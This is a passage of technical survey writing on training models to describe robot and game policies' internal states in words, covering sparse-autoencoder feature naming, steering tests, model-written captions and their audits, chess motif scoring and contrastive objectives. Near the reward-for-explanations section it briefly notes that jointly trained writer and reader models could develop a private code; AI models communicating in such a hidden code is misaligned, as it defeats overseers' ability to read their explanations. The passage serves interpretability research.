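To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the classifier's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the long route's first move to the square where that route starts. When they made these changes in the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random directions of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

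This is good evidence that a label taken from later behaviour can describe something in the present state. The label can still be wrong for that state, because DRC revises its plans. In one example, the agent first planned to push a box to one target and then switched to another. The recorded behaviour contains only the final target, so the label on the earlier state misdescribes the plan at that time. If such changes follow a pattern, the translator with the lowest loss learns the pattern and reports the final plan from the start, which again substitutes the policy's future for its present state.

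This agent revises its plans fairly often. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps, the plans they decoded matched its later behaviour increasingly well as it kept computing. A large language model trained to translate the agent's states could correct an early plan instead of reporting it, which a small classifier has little capacity to do. Limiting labels to the next few actions reduces this problem.

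### Closing too early or misjudging the bowl

A correct action label can fail to explain why a policy made a mistake. When the gripper closes short of the bowl, the policy may have misjudged the position or decided to close too early, and the label "the gripper will close" fits both explanations. Ahmed and colleagues designed MIND to tell them apart by reading state and decision concepts together.

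#### Splitting the state into features

MIND looks for the concepts in the features of a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation vector x as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Each uᵢ is the direction of one feature in the policy's activation space, and αᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. The vector b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so most of the αᵢ end up at exactly zero. A higher λ leaves fewer features active. This training uses no labels.

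For OpenVLA, each vector has 4,096 coordinates and the list has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at a time. On one set of tasks, the reconstruction missed 19.5% of the variance in the data used for fitting and 22.3% in data with new starting arrangements. MIND has no access to anything the policy represents in the missed variance.

#### Naming the features

The names come from MIND's fixed list of concepts. For each feature and concept, a program compares the feature's activity with the concept labels and calculates two numbers:

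- Precision is the share of the feature's activations during which the concept is true.
- Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences during which the feature is active.

A name must have a precision of at least 0.9, a recall of at least 0.05 and at least 50 activations. If several names qualify, the one with the highest recall is used.

Suppose a feature is active in 200 frames, and the gripper closes next in 186 of them. The label "the gripper closes next" then has a precision of 186/200 = 0.93. If the gripper closes next in 600 frames overall, the label's recall is 186/600 = 0.31. The label "the gripper is near the bowl" is true in 190 of the 200 frames, a precision of 0.95, but it is true in 1,900 frames overall, so its recall is only 0.10. The feature is therefore named "the gripper closes next".

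The program also tries counting a feature as active only when it exceeds 10%, 20% or 30% of its maximum. If the feature in the example is active in 100 frames at the 30% threshold, and 98 of them are correct, precision rises to 0.98 but recall falls to 0.16, so the original threshold still scores higher.

Each name then has to pass the same thresholds on new episodes. The feature must be active in at least five of them, and no single episode may account for more than half of its activations. On OpenVLA with new starting arrangements, between 15 and 31 features kept a decision name and between 13 and 28 kept a state name, depending on the task set. Individual neurons, random directions and an autoencoder fitted to an untrained copy of the policy produced no names that passed.

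This test is too easy to pass for some concepts. On the physical robot, 3,231 random directions in π0.5's action expert passed it for concepts that apply to every action position at once, such as "the hand is open". Ahmed and colleagues therefore count these concepts separately.

#### Reading a failure

While the robot runs, MIND tracks the named features and computes a failure score from their recent activity. If the score stays above a threshold for three frames, MIND raises an alarm. In its basic form, the score is a weighted sum, so MIND can calculate how much each concept contributed. On π0.5 in simulation, a monitor using the named features separated failed from successful episodes about as well as one using the full activations (areas under the ROC curve of 0.991 and 0.988).

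In one failed attempt by OpenVLA to pick up the black bowl, the decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence for the alarm, and no feature for "the bowl is grasped" became active. Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as closing too early. If the feature for "the gripper is near the bowl" had been active while the simulator showed a gap of 4 cm, a misjudged position would have been the better explanation.

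This reasoning relies heavily on features being inactive, and the naming rule gives weak support for conclusions drawn from inactivity. A feature with a recall of 0.05 is inactive in 95% of the frames in which its concept is true, so its inactivity is weak evidence about whether the policy represents the bowl as near, unless other features with the same name are inactive too. A feature named for a state concept may also track something else. If a feature tracked the policy's estimate of the bowl's position, it would disagree with the simulator whenever that estimate was wrong, which would lower its precision and might leave it unnamed.

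The written notes reflect these limits. On OpenVLA, a language model correctly answered 85–89% of questions about the record of active features, but it got only 15 of 48 failure categories right (2 of 19, 9 of 14 and 4 of 15 on the three sets of tasks) because the concept list was too coarse. Its prompt included the mechanical rule's category, and it kept that category in 41 cases, so its results are far from independent of the rule's. For π0.5, where a third of the categories were right, a finer list might not be enough, because linear classifiers on the action expert could not detect the phases that distinguish the types of failure.

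### Predicting an action without causing it

A precise name only shows that a feature is active when the action follows. To test whether the feature affects the action, Ahmed and colleagues held it at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while OpenVLA controlled the simulated arm. They tested 14 motion concepts on tasks that MIND had never used, with six to eight starting arrangements per set of tasks.

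For 12 of the 14, the arm then moved as the concept predicted. The share of steps in the named direction rose from between 0 and 25% to between 92 and 100%. Other features and random directions, at the same strength, raised that share by at most 8 percentage points. The two exceptions were downward movements, where the share rose from 34% to 68% and from 35% to 54%. Adding together all the features named for moving down brought both to 100%, so the policy seems to spread that decision over several features.

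When no feature had kept its name for a concept, the researchers used the best-matching feature with a precision above 0.5, so the result isn't purely a test of the names. The test also covers only decision concepts, so it provides no evidence that OpenVLA uses the features named "near the bowl" or "grasped" when it decides to close the gripper. Explaining the failure would require that evidence.

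In the same test on π0.5, the feature named for moving along +x had the opposite effect. Forcing it on reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while forcing on random features gave 48%. Ahmed and colleagues also found the reversal in classifiers trained directly on the action labels, so the autoencoder did not cause it. Features that did push the arm towards +x were active mostly when it moved in other directions. Forcing on one of them raised the share to 100% and reduced task success from 100% to zero.

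A quantity inside a policy can predict a large movement even if raising it makes the movement smaller. Suppose that a policy computes its movement from two internal quantities as a = 2u − w, and that w is always 1.5 times u in ordinary episodes. Then a = 0.5u = w/3, so a high w predicts a large positive movement. But raising w alone by 1 lowers a by 1. Whether π0.5 works this way is unknown, but a translator trained on its next actions could learn this kind of relation. Its predictions would be correct in every ordinary episode, but an engineer who relied on them and raised such a quantity to get a larger movement would get a smaller one.

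#### Using the intervention as the label

A developer can train on such experiments directly, as *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) does for language models. The researchers took pairs of prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", copied part of the model's activations from one into the other, and recorded whether its answer changed, for example from France to Italy. They then trained a second model to predict the outcome, with equal numbers of changed and unchanged cases. All the models trained this way did better than their untrained versions, which mostly performed at about chance.

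For the arm, a developer would record one state with the bowl on the left and another with it on the right, copy some activations from the second into the first, and let the policy compute its next command. The pair contains the original state, a question about the change, and an answer such as "The arm would move right." Labelling one command takes only a partial pass through the network, while labelling a whole movement requires a simulator run. Copying activations from a real episode is safer than forcing a feature to 1.5 times its maximum, which can create states the policy never enters by itself.

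In the experiments with language models, Qwen3-8B explained itself better than other models explained it, apparently because a model has some advantage in predicting its own computations. A robot's translator is a different network from the policy, so it may lack that advantage and need more examples.

The answer to an intervention question must also attribute the effect only to what the experiment changed. Copying a whole layer of activations transfers the bowl's position, the arm's destination and the planned grip together. That justifies the answer "the arm would move right with these activations". To justify "the arm would move right because the policy represents the bowl on the right", an experiment would have to change the represented position alone. The experiments with Grant and colleagues' copied layers show how easily a stored destination can have the same effect.

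## Having a language model write the descriptions

Labels computed from motor commands can show that the gripper will close, but not that the bowl is lying on its side. Labels from a simulator can include the tilted bowl if someone has put it on a predefined list of facts to record. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, can describe the scene in ordinary sentences without such a list. In *How to Instruct Your Robot*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one to caption short clips of robot recordings for about a tenth of a cent per caption, so a million captions would cost roughly $1,100.

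The language model is given the episode but not the policy's state h. This matters less for captions, which state what happened, than for rationales, which state why. When asked for a reason, the model describes what a sensible agent in that situation would have been thinking, which may not match h. Captions and rationales therefore need separate treatment.

### From frames to a caption

The procedure has five steps:

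1. Choose what the model will see, either images from the episode or a text log of it.
2. Decide what else to tell it, such as the instruction, the motor commands or facts from a simulator.
3. Write a prompt that fixes the question, the length and the format, and allows the answer "cannot tell".
4. Discard outputs that contradict the log.
5. Have people check a random sample before training starts.

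For step 80 of the bowl task, a developer might send the model the images from steps 60, 70 and 80, add the line "the hand has moved down 6 cm since step 60", and ask where the gripper is relative to the bowl. The developer would leave out images from after step 80, as they should for human annotators.

Researchers built most existing pipelines to label recordings for training new policies, and some of their choices would harm a translator trained on the output. In *Vision-Language-Action Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) sent OpenAI's GPT-4o the first, middle and last image of each episode and its human-written instruction. The prompt asks for a caption of the first image that leaves out the robot, and for questions whose answers stay the same in all three images. The second rule excludes questions such as "Is the gripper holding the bowl?", whose answer changes during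 the episode. The remaining facts are true throughout the episode, so a translator could learn from them to recognise the scene but not to tell one moment from another.

DeMiAn, the pipeline of Kim and colleagues, comes closer to what a translator needs. It works on short segments, each with its own label, such as "open the drawer". For each segment, the model receives up to ten evenly spaced images, the task, a list of objects and the labels of the neighbouring segments. In four separate requests, it describes the movement, the scene, the arm's posture and the segment's purpose, in at most two sentences each. The neighbouring labels help the model interpret a short clip, but they also reveal what comes next. A caption could therefore mention a plate while the arm is still reaching for a bowl, even if the policy's state contains nothing about the plate at that point.

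### How often the labels are right

Several groups have had people check samples of model-written labels. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to label mobile-robot recordings that had no text. The model was first given images from a whole drive and wrote several instructions that could have led to it, known as hindsight labels. It was then given a list of the robot's turns, computed from the robot's path, and removed the instructions that did not fit.

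The model also wrote counterfactual labels. Where the robot had turned one way, the model described something else the robot could have done, such as turning left towards a door, and a small separate policy generated the movement. A counterfactual label therefore describes the small policy's behaviour and would be a poor description of the state of the policy that originally drove the robot.

In *Physical Words*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a GPT model to divide demonstrations by robots and human hands into stages and label each stage with one of 16 verbs, such as "pick", "rotate" or "insert". Xia and colleagues, whose rule for naming robot movements was described earlier, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label videos of human hands because those videos came with no measured positions.

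| What the model labelled | What counted as right | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drives, hindsight instruction | Objects, motion and the relation between them all correct | 220 | About 60% |
| Robot drives, counterfactual instruction | The same, and no likely collision | 220 | About 70% |
| Robot-arm episodes, with the human instruction | No obvious errors (half a point for minor ones) | 100 | 95.4% |
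| Robot-arm episodes, without the instruction | The same | 100 | 45.0% |
| Human-hand videos, instruction | Accurate and reasonable in context | 300 | 96.7% |
| Human-hand videos, grasp or release | Correct according to a professional annotator | 500 | 96.4% |
| Human-hand videos, direction of movement | The same | 500 | 82.4% |
| Robot and hand demonstrations, one of 16 verbs | Same verb as a human annotator | 500 | 95% |

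These figures can't be used to rank the models or the methods. Choosing one of 16 verbs is easier than writing a sentence about a route through a building, and checking against a strict standard with three conditions finds more errors than looking for obvious mistakes. Scenes like those in the hand videos are also more common on the internet than robot arms. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o are both well behind the best models of late 2026, so a new audit might give higher figures throughout.

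Comparisons within a single study are safer. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the same model scored less than half as well when it had to work out the task from the images instead of being given the instruction. Its most common errors without the instruction were ignoring what the images showed (32.5%), reversing the order of events (10.2%) and inventing small objects (5.7%).

The instruction improves the labels because it tells the model what was supposed to happen, which in a successful episode is also what did happen. In a failed episode it can mislead the model, which is a problem if the labels are meant to explain failures. If the gripper closes short of the bowl and the prompt contains "put the bowl on the plate", the instruction biases the model toward reporting a grasp. An audit of successful demonstrations cannot detect this bias, so failed attempts need a separate score.

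### Why movement and order cause more errors than objects

In the audit of the robot drives, the model recognised objects and structures well, and most of its errors were about how the movement related to them. For example, one label was an instruction to move along a pathway toward a building, but the robot had left the path to get there. The hand videos show a similar gap, with 96.4% for grasps and 82.4% for directions, although some of those directions are probably ambiguous diagonals.

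Identifying a movement, unlike identifying an object, requires comparing several images. Their order matters too, because opening a drawer can produce the same three images as closing it, in reverse. Kamath and colleagues also found that image captions, which supply much of these models' training on pictures, rarely describe spatial relations and almost never describe order in time.

Sparse sampling makes this worse. Three images from a 200-step episode are about 100 steps apart, and ten images are about 22 steps apart. A gripper can close and reopen between two consecutive images. Both images then show an open gripper, and nothing in them shows that it closed.

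Intention is harder still to describe, because images don't show it. Most of the errors that Liu and colleagues report involve ambiguous or incidental movements, such as fingers tapping on the table during a pause, which the model labelled "click". None of the 16 verbs describes a movement without a purpose, so the list biases the model towards assigning one.

The easiest way to fix errors in describing movement is to take the movement from measurements. A program can compute the direction and the state of the gripper, and the language model can add the objects. The prompt should include the program's text as a fact, and the filter can check that the final sentence still matches it.

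### Filtering doubtful labels

The filter in CAST cut the number of hindsight labels from 320,000 to 65,000 and the number of recorded drives from 65,000 to 16,000. Even so, only about 60% of the labels that people checked were fully correct. The filter compared text with a list of turns, so it could not distinguish "turn left toward the chair" from "turn left away from the chair".

Labels of this quality can still be useful for training a policy. Glossop and colleagues found that a robot trained on both kinds of label followed instructions much better than one trained on the hindsight labels alone. This doesn't show that the labels are good enough to train a translator. A policy only needs different texts to tend to go with different movements, whereas a translator learns to reproduce the text itself.

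The damage from wrong labels depends on their pattern. If 60% of the labels for a certain state are right and the other 40% are wrong in many different ways, a translator that outputs its most probable answer will still be right, because the correct description is the most common label. But the translator will learn a regular error, such as writing "grasped" whenever the hand hides the gap, just as it would from human labellers. A developer should therefore check the errors found in an audit for common causes, which can't be seen from the overall error rate.

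A developer can score each label for reliability and give low-scoring labels less weight in training instead of discarding them. The score might come from a second model that compares the text with the images, or from asking the same model five times and counting how often its answers agree. Repeating the question exposes random errors but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

Weights also change what the translator learns. With a weight w(h, d) on each pair, the translator with the lowest loss gives

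q(d | h) ∝ w(h, d) · p(d | h)

Suppose that for some state, half the labels are "the bowl is held" and half are "the bowl is slipping". Slipping is hard to see, so the reliability score gives those labels a weight of 0.25 and the others a weight of 1. The translator then gives "slipping" a probability of 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.5) = 0.2 instead of 0.5, so it under-reports the event an engineer most wants to know about. Giving all labels for the same moment the same weight avoids this, because a weight that depends only on h cancels out of the formula.

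### More wordings and more subjects

Language models can also rewrite existing labels. In *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) wanted to replace the repetitive and meaningless instructions in their robot datasets. They gave an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, the original instruction and a sample of images from each episode, and asked for a new instruction of roughly a given number of words, which they chose at random to make the results more varied. The number of distinct labels rose from 71,121 to 146,485, or from 22% to 46% of the total.

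As with reworded templates, varying the wording does not necessarily add facts. If a label has eight equally likely wordings and the writer's choice among them does not depend on h, the entropy of the text rises by log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and so does the lowest loss any translator can reach. Varied wording does help a translator understand questions phrased in different ways.

Because the label length is random, the translator can't tell from h whether to produce 5 words or 25. Including the requested length in the translator's question solves this. A long target may also lead the writer to pad the description of a simple scene with details that aren't in its input, which is a reason to audit long and short labels separately.

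DeMiAn adds captions that differ in subject rather than wording. Kim and colleagues trained copies of a VLA on each of its four kinds of caption and compared them with a copy trained on the task label alone. On 17 simulated kitchen tasks, the copy trained on labels alone succeeded 44% of the time and the copy trained with captions about movement 46%. The effect varied widely by task and kind of caption. Captions about movement raised success at sliding a dishwasher rack from 38% to 75%, while captions about posture or purpose were much less useful in the kitchen. On another benchmark, captions about the scene added 13 points on tasks that involved picking up an object, and captions about purpose added 8 points on tasks that involved placing one object next to another.

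Choosing the best kind of caption for each task would have given 52% in the kitchen, although choosing after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates the benefit. These numbers measure how well a policy acts when given the captions as input, not whether the captions are true. A caption can help a policy without describing any state the policy had before receiving it. When collecting data for a translator, it helps to request each subject separately and attach the matching question to each answer, because a single request for "a description" lets the writer choose the subject.

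### Summaries written from a log

Some policies produce no useful images. A trading system's record consists of orders and prices, and a chess program's consists of moves. Even for the robot arm, a developer can replace the images with a text log containing lines such as "step 80: gripper open, 7 cm from the bowl, command down 1.8 cm". A model that reads this log can't mistake the arm for another object, and the order of events is explicit.

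The drawback is that the language model has only the information in the log, so its summary may add little beyond better grammar. For example, the model that wrote the failure notes for Ahmed and colleagues mostly repeated the mechanical rule's result.

A language model can also read the logs of many episodes and summarise how the policy behaves, for example "The arm usually comes down from the left and closes early when the bowl is far away." Engineers may find this more useful than any single caption, but it is a poor label because, like a repeated instruction, it pairs the same text with many different states. It is better used like the annotators' "what would it do if" questions, to suggest experiments such as moving the bowl farther away.

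### Reasons that the writer has to invent

A language model that writes a rationale r for a robot's movement normally sees only the images o and the action a. The rationale's probability is therefore p(r | o, a), which does not include the policy state h. Two policies that make the same movement in the same scene will receive the same rationale, even if they computed the movement differently.

The robot policies that Zhang and colleagues tested include π0.5 and the older π0. When an object is moved, π0.5's attention follows it, but π0's does not. This difference isn't visible in the original video, where the object is in its usual place, so a language model watching either policy would write something like "The arm moves left because it sees the bowl there." That explanation is at least partly right for π0.5 and much more doubtful for π0.

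A translator can learn to produce such rationales very well. It recovers the scene and the coming action from h, which may really contain both, and then reasons about them as the language model did when it wrote the labels. Its answers will therefore match the labels on new episodes. An engineer will read a sensible motive for every movement, including movements that had no such cause. The same problem affects QUEEN, which learned partly from explanations that a language model wrote, and would affect a model that explains trades from a price chart.

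Using a better language model doesn't remove this bias. It will make fewer mistakes about the bowl and the plate and describe more convincingly what a sensible agent would think, but it still lacks evidence about this particular policy. A developer can supply some by adding experimental results to the prompt, such as "When the bowl stood 15 cm to the right, the arm still went to this spot." The language model can then replace "because it sees the bowl there" with a reason that fits both episodes.

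### Testing reasons on nearby positions

Chess engines can generate and evaluate any number of related positions, which makes it possible to test reasons for moves in bulk. Press and Golubev (2026) used this in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* to test whether the reasons language models give for a move also hold in related positions.

Each explanation gives the reason the chess engine, Stockfish 18, prefers one move to another. The reason consists of one or more motifs, which are properties that a position either has or lacks, such as "the side to move is ahead in material". The language model writes each motif as a short program so that a computer can check it on any board.

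The test uses 100 positions from master-level games. In each, the best move keeps an advantage of 0.75 to 1.25 pawns and a weaker move loses it. Stockfish plays on from both moves along several plausible lines until it reaches quiet positions, which have no check or immediate capture. A good motif should be true of the quiet positions that follow the best move (the positives) and false of those that follow the weaker move (the negatives).

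Separating the two groups is too easy a test on its own. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates them perfectly, but only because the two moves led to different pawn structures. Press and Golubev therefore add nearby negatives, which they make by following a good line almost to its end and then replacing one late move with a weaker one that loses the advantage. The resulting board looks much like a positive and still has the pawn on d6. A motif that is still true of this board does not explain the advantage.

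The language model sees four positives and four negatives, and never a nearby negative. Its motifs then face eight new boards of each kind, and

score = min(accuracy on positives, accuracy on negatives, accuracy on nearby negatives)

When asked directly for three motifs per position, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.2%. The best of the eight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 17.3%. One motif from Fable 5 checked only whether White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5. It was true of the examples but also of every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

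#### Building a stock of motifs first

Their method, BinProp, looks for general motifs before it explains any move. It uses 100,000 positions in which the side to move is clearly better and 100,000 in which it is clearly worse. In each of 100 rounds, the language model proposes a motif f, and a program computes

Δ(f) = P(f is true | winning) − P(f is true | losing)

The motif "ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if its Δ exceeds one point and it does not overlap too much with a motif already in the collection. When two overlap heavily, BinProp keeps the one with the larger Δ. To explain a move, it picks the motifs that have a large Δ and fit the eight example boards well.

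With this method, Fable 5 rose from 3.1% to 29.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 6.2% to 20.5%. All eight models improved, although the gain for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was small enough to be chance. Press and Golubev then applied the method to three other games, with the following results for Fable 5:

| Game | Asked directly | With BinProp | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3.1% | 29.6% | 8 of 8 |
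| Go | 15.9% | 31.4% | 8 of 8 |
| Draughts | 35.5% | 24.1% | 7 of 8 |
| Shogi | 26.9% | 32.7% | 8 of 8 |

A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across three groups of boards, so a motif that gives the same answer on every board scores zero. Tossing a coin for each board would score about 35% on average, because the lowest of three results near 50% is usually below 50%. The best chess score, 29.6%, is lower than that, so many of the selected motifs must fail badly on at least one group. BinProp made the reasons much less brittle, but it did not find good reasons for most moves.

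It is also unclear which part of the method helps. In shorter runs, three of the four strongest models did better when they proposed motifs independently, without feedback on earlier attempts. Checking that motifs fitted the example boards was the important step in choosing them for a move. Without that check, one model's score fell from 17.8% to 1.6%. Choosing randomly among the motifs that passed the check worked about as well as using BinProp's ranking.

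#### What strong players preferred

In a blind test, fifteen titled players compared explanations that the same language model wrote with and without BinProp. They preferred the BinProp version in 59.9% of 232 answers, with a 95% interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes an even split. They chose the explanation with the higher score in 60.8% of cases (49.8% to 71.5%). Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time.

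On questions where all the players agreed, they preferred BinProp 74.6% of the time, but there were only 71 such answers and the interval is wide (48.4% to 94.7%). They chose the higher-scoring explanation slightly more often, at 77.5% (52.9% to 95.2%). The players probably favour motifs that generalise, though the evidence is weak. Another experiment gives the score stronger support. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from random sets of ten motifs, and evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed more often with Stockfish about which line was better (a correlation of 0.66).

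#### From motifs to training labels

The score applies to the program, not to the sentence that a reader sees. A later step writes that sentence from the facts that made the program return "true", such as which piece attacks which square, and a script checks those facts against the board. This is a good design for labels because every statement has a recorded basis. The facts that applied on the board would make a better label than the motif's name, which would be vague for most motifs. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several ideas, and one of them can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king.

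Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well motifs separate good positions from bad ones, not whether the motifs reproduce the engine's reasoning. BinProp never looks inside an engine, so a motif that passes the test is a well-founded statement about chess that a network such as Lc0 may or may not represent. A developer could run the motif programs on positions from Lc0's games, record h for each position, and keep the motifs that have a measurable effect on Lc0's choice of move.

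Nearby negatives apply more directly to the robot arm. Suppose a language model writes "The gripper closes because the rim is between the fingers." The developer reruns the episode from a few steps earlier with the bowl shifted 4 cm to the side. If the gripper closes anyway, the rationale is wrong for this policy and should not become a label. Unlike the chess test, this one checks the reason against the policy's own decision as well as against the world.

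### Rewarding text that predicts the decision

A developer can build this kind of check into the writer's training. The writer produces an explanation e, and a second model, the reader, uses it to predict what the policy did. The reward is the improvement in the prediction:

reward = log p(a | o, e) − log p(a | o)

Suppose the reader gives "the gripper closes" a probability of 0.5 from the image alone. After reading "The rim is between the fingers", it gives 0.9, so the reward is log(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.59. An explanation that misleads the reader into lowering the probability gets a negative reward. The writer still does not see h, but the policy's decisions now influence what it writes, which they do not do for an ordinary rationale.

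The writer can get the highest reward by stating the decision without explaining it. For example, "The gripper will close" raises the probability to almost 1 and earns 0.69. Removing words for actions from the text helps a little, but the writer can still hint at the decision. A stronger remedy is to give the reader an explanation from one situation and have it predict the policy's decisions in others. If the bowl moves and the arm still goes to the old place, "The arm goes to where the bowl usually stands" would lead the reader to predict this, unlike "The arm goes to the bowl." The reader's weights should also stay fixed, because if both models train together, they can develop a private code in which "rim" means "close" whatever the fingers are doing.

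Press and Golubev describe a chess study by Cui and colleagues that similarly tests explanations by putting them to use. A language model turns an engine's lines into a written plan, people or other language models follow the plan in puzzles, and Stockfish rates the positions they reach. Plans written by an adapted version of this method scored only 2.4% on the nearby-negative test. The score is harsh because the plans were meant to guide play, and another model first had to convert them into yes-or-no programs. Still, it shows that an explanation designed for one test can do badly on another, so the choice of reward matters.

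Even a text that predicts every decision can be a flawed label, because it describes how the policy behaves across situations, and a particular state may contain only part of what it describes. For example, "The arm goes to where the bowl usually stands" may summarise a habit stored in the policy's weights, while the state h contains only a destination. Pairing the sentence with h would then teach the translator to recognise the policy's habits and report them as if it had read them in the state.

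## Matching states to text by contrastive training, shared situations or reconstruction

Cross-entropy trains a translator to reproduce the text paired with each state, but there are other objectives. Contrastive training rewards a model for picking the description that belongs to a state. Belief matching matches a policy's vector to the phrase people use in the situations where the policy produces it. Natural language autoencoders reward a description if a second network can rebuild the state from it. Contrastive training usually needs as many pairs as cross-entropy does. The other two need fewer, but they still rely on text from people or language models.

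### Picking out the right description

Contrastive training uses two encoders, which turn a state h and a description d into vectors of the same length. The score s(h, d) is the dot product of these vectors, divided by a constant. For a batch of N pairs, the model scores every state against every description, and training minimises the InfoNCE loss:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp s(hᵢ, dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(hᵢ, dⱼ) ]

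The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right description out of the N in the batch. Most systems also apply the loss in the other direction, choosing the right state for each description, and average the two losses.

Suppose one state in a batch of three has the description "The arm gently lowers the bowl onto the plate." The table shows the loss for that state in two different batches.

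| The other two descriptions | Score of the right description | Scores of the other two | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The arm opens the drawer." "The arm pushes the cup." | 5 | 0 and 0 | 0.013 |
| "The arm abruptly lowers the bowl onto the plate." "The arm pushes the cup." | 5 | 5 and 0 | 0.70 |

In the first batch, detecting the bowl is enough to bring the loss close to zero, so the state encoder has almost no incentive to capture "gently". In the second, the loss stays at about 0.7 until the state's vector reflects how the arm is moving. The gradient that lowers a wrong description's score is proportional to the probability the model gives that description, which is 0.007 for the drawer and 0.5 for the abrupt movement. Contrastive training can therefore omit details that the descriptions mention, whereas a cross-entropy translator has to predict the word "gently" whatever else is in the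 batch.

Random batches rarely contain such close alternatives. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Which Negatives Matter?* while fine-tuning a model that matches photographs with long captions. During the first pass through the data, the loss fell below 0.001 on 80% of the batches they measured. Over the whole run, the gradient was numerically zero in 47% of measurements, although the model still confused the most similar captions. The model was pretrained on many images and captions, so a state encoder trained from scratch would probably take longer to reach near-zero loss.

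Batch size also limits what a low loss can prove. If I(h; d) is the information that a state carries about its description, then

I(h; d) ≥ log N − L

Even a loss of zero on batches of 128 therefore shows only that the state carries at least 7 bits about its description. The same weakness may explain why the CPC|A agent, which learned by picking out true future images, stored little about the colours and shapes of objects.

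### What the scores measure

With enough data and flexible encoders, the scores that minimise the loss are, up to a constant,

s(h, d) = log [ p(d | h) / p(d) ]

where p(d) is how often the description occurs across all states. A cross-entropy translator learns only the numerator. The difference matters for filling in. When 90% of bowls are red and h does not encode colour, the cross-entropy translator gives "red" a probability of 0.9. The contrastive ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1 for "red" and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for "blue", so the two scores tie and the lack of evidence is visible.

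Using ratios doesn't remove other errors. If 99% of the bowls in kitchens are red and h encodes the kitchen, the ratios are 1.1 for "red" and 0.1 for "blue", so the model again appears to detect colour. Substitution can also still occur, because p(d | h) still depends on what the labeller could see.

### Getting a sentence from the scores

The simplest way to produce a caption is retrieval, in which a program scores a list of candidate sentences and outputs the one with the highest score. The program can choose a wrong sentence but can't make one up, and it can't describe anything the list doesn't cover.

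Retrieval also favours unusual descriptions. Suppose "The gripper closes" makes up 60% of the descriptions of a state and 30% of all descriptions, a ratio of 2. "The gripper closes on the rim" makes up 20% of the descriptions of that state and 2% of all descriptions, a ratio of 10. Retrieval outputs the sentence about the rim, although it is less likely for that state. Adding log p(d) to the scores gives the more likely sentence, but also brings back the preference for "red".

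The alternative is a decoder, a language model that takes the state's vector from the shared space and writes a sentence. It is trained on pairs with a cross-entropy loss, so like any other translator it can fill in details that the vector doesn't contain. It also can't recover anything the state encoder has discarded.

In *Contrastive Language, Action, and State Pre-training for Robot Learning*, Rana, Melnik and Sünderhauf (2023) tested both methods with a system called CLASP. Their data came from Language-Table, a collection of real and simulated episodes in which a robot arm pushes blocks around a board. One encoder processed an episode's images and actions, and another processed its description. Because one behaviour can have many correct descriptions, each encoder produced a probability distribution over vectors, and training used samples from it. To generate captions, a small network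 converted the episode's vector into inputs for the language model GPT-2, much as LLAMIA's projector does for a chess state.

| Test | CLASP | CLASP without distributions | Captioner without a shared space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a correct caption for a new episode | 46.6% | 40.0% | 26.6% |
| Retrieve the right text for an episode | 73.3% | 40.0% | – |
| Retrieve the right episode for a text | 66.7% | 86.7% | – |

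Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of fifteenths, so the test may have contained as few as 15 episodes. In that case, the distributions improved only one caption. CLASP showed early on that the approach can work, but its results are weak evidence of how well it works.

Many of the wrong captions confused similar objects, such as a yellow pentagon and a yellow star. Rana and colleagues attribute this to their image encoder, a frozen copy of the image-text model CLIP, which was not designed for such fine distinctions. In a translator, the frozen network is the policy itself. If the captions confuse a pentagon and a star, either the policy does not distinguish them or the state encoder has discarded the difference. Training a simple classifier directly on h can help identify the cause.

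### Correct descriptions that count as wrong

InfoNCE treats every description in the batch except the state's own as wrong. If another state has the same description, that description is a false negative. Identical texts get identical scores, so the loss for each of the two states can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69. A loss of 0.7 can therefore mean either that the encoder hasn't learned a distinction in the descriptions or that there is none to learn. If the two descriptions are paraphrases, the loss can fall further, but only if the model learns to separate texts that mean the same thing.

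#### Allowing several matches

Jun, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026), in *How You Move Tells What You'll Do*, use a multi-positive loss, which counts every description of the same action as correct:

Lᵢ = −log [ Σ exp s(hᵢ, dⱼ) over all correct j / Σ exp s(hᵢ, dⱼ) over all j ]

The model matches the path of a head-mounted camera to text describing what the wearer is doing. If two correct descriptions score 5 and a wrong one scores 0, the loss is 0.003 instead of about 0.7.

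The repair can't restore differences that the descriptions omit. Gentle and rough whisking share the description "whisk the eggs", so the loss treats them as equivalent, although only rough whisking splatters the eggs. In a related experiment, Jun and colleagues predicted features of future video. Knowing the camera's future path reduced the error about twenty times as much as knowing the description of the action, and adding the description to the path reduced it almost no further.

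Identical situations can reveal false negatives too. *RAIL* (2026), which aligns the representations of a teacher policy and a student policy, counts two samples as a match if either policy received the same observation in both. In chess, the same opening position occurs in thousands of games with different comments, all of which should count as correct for its state.

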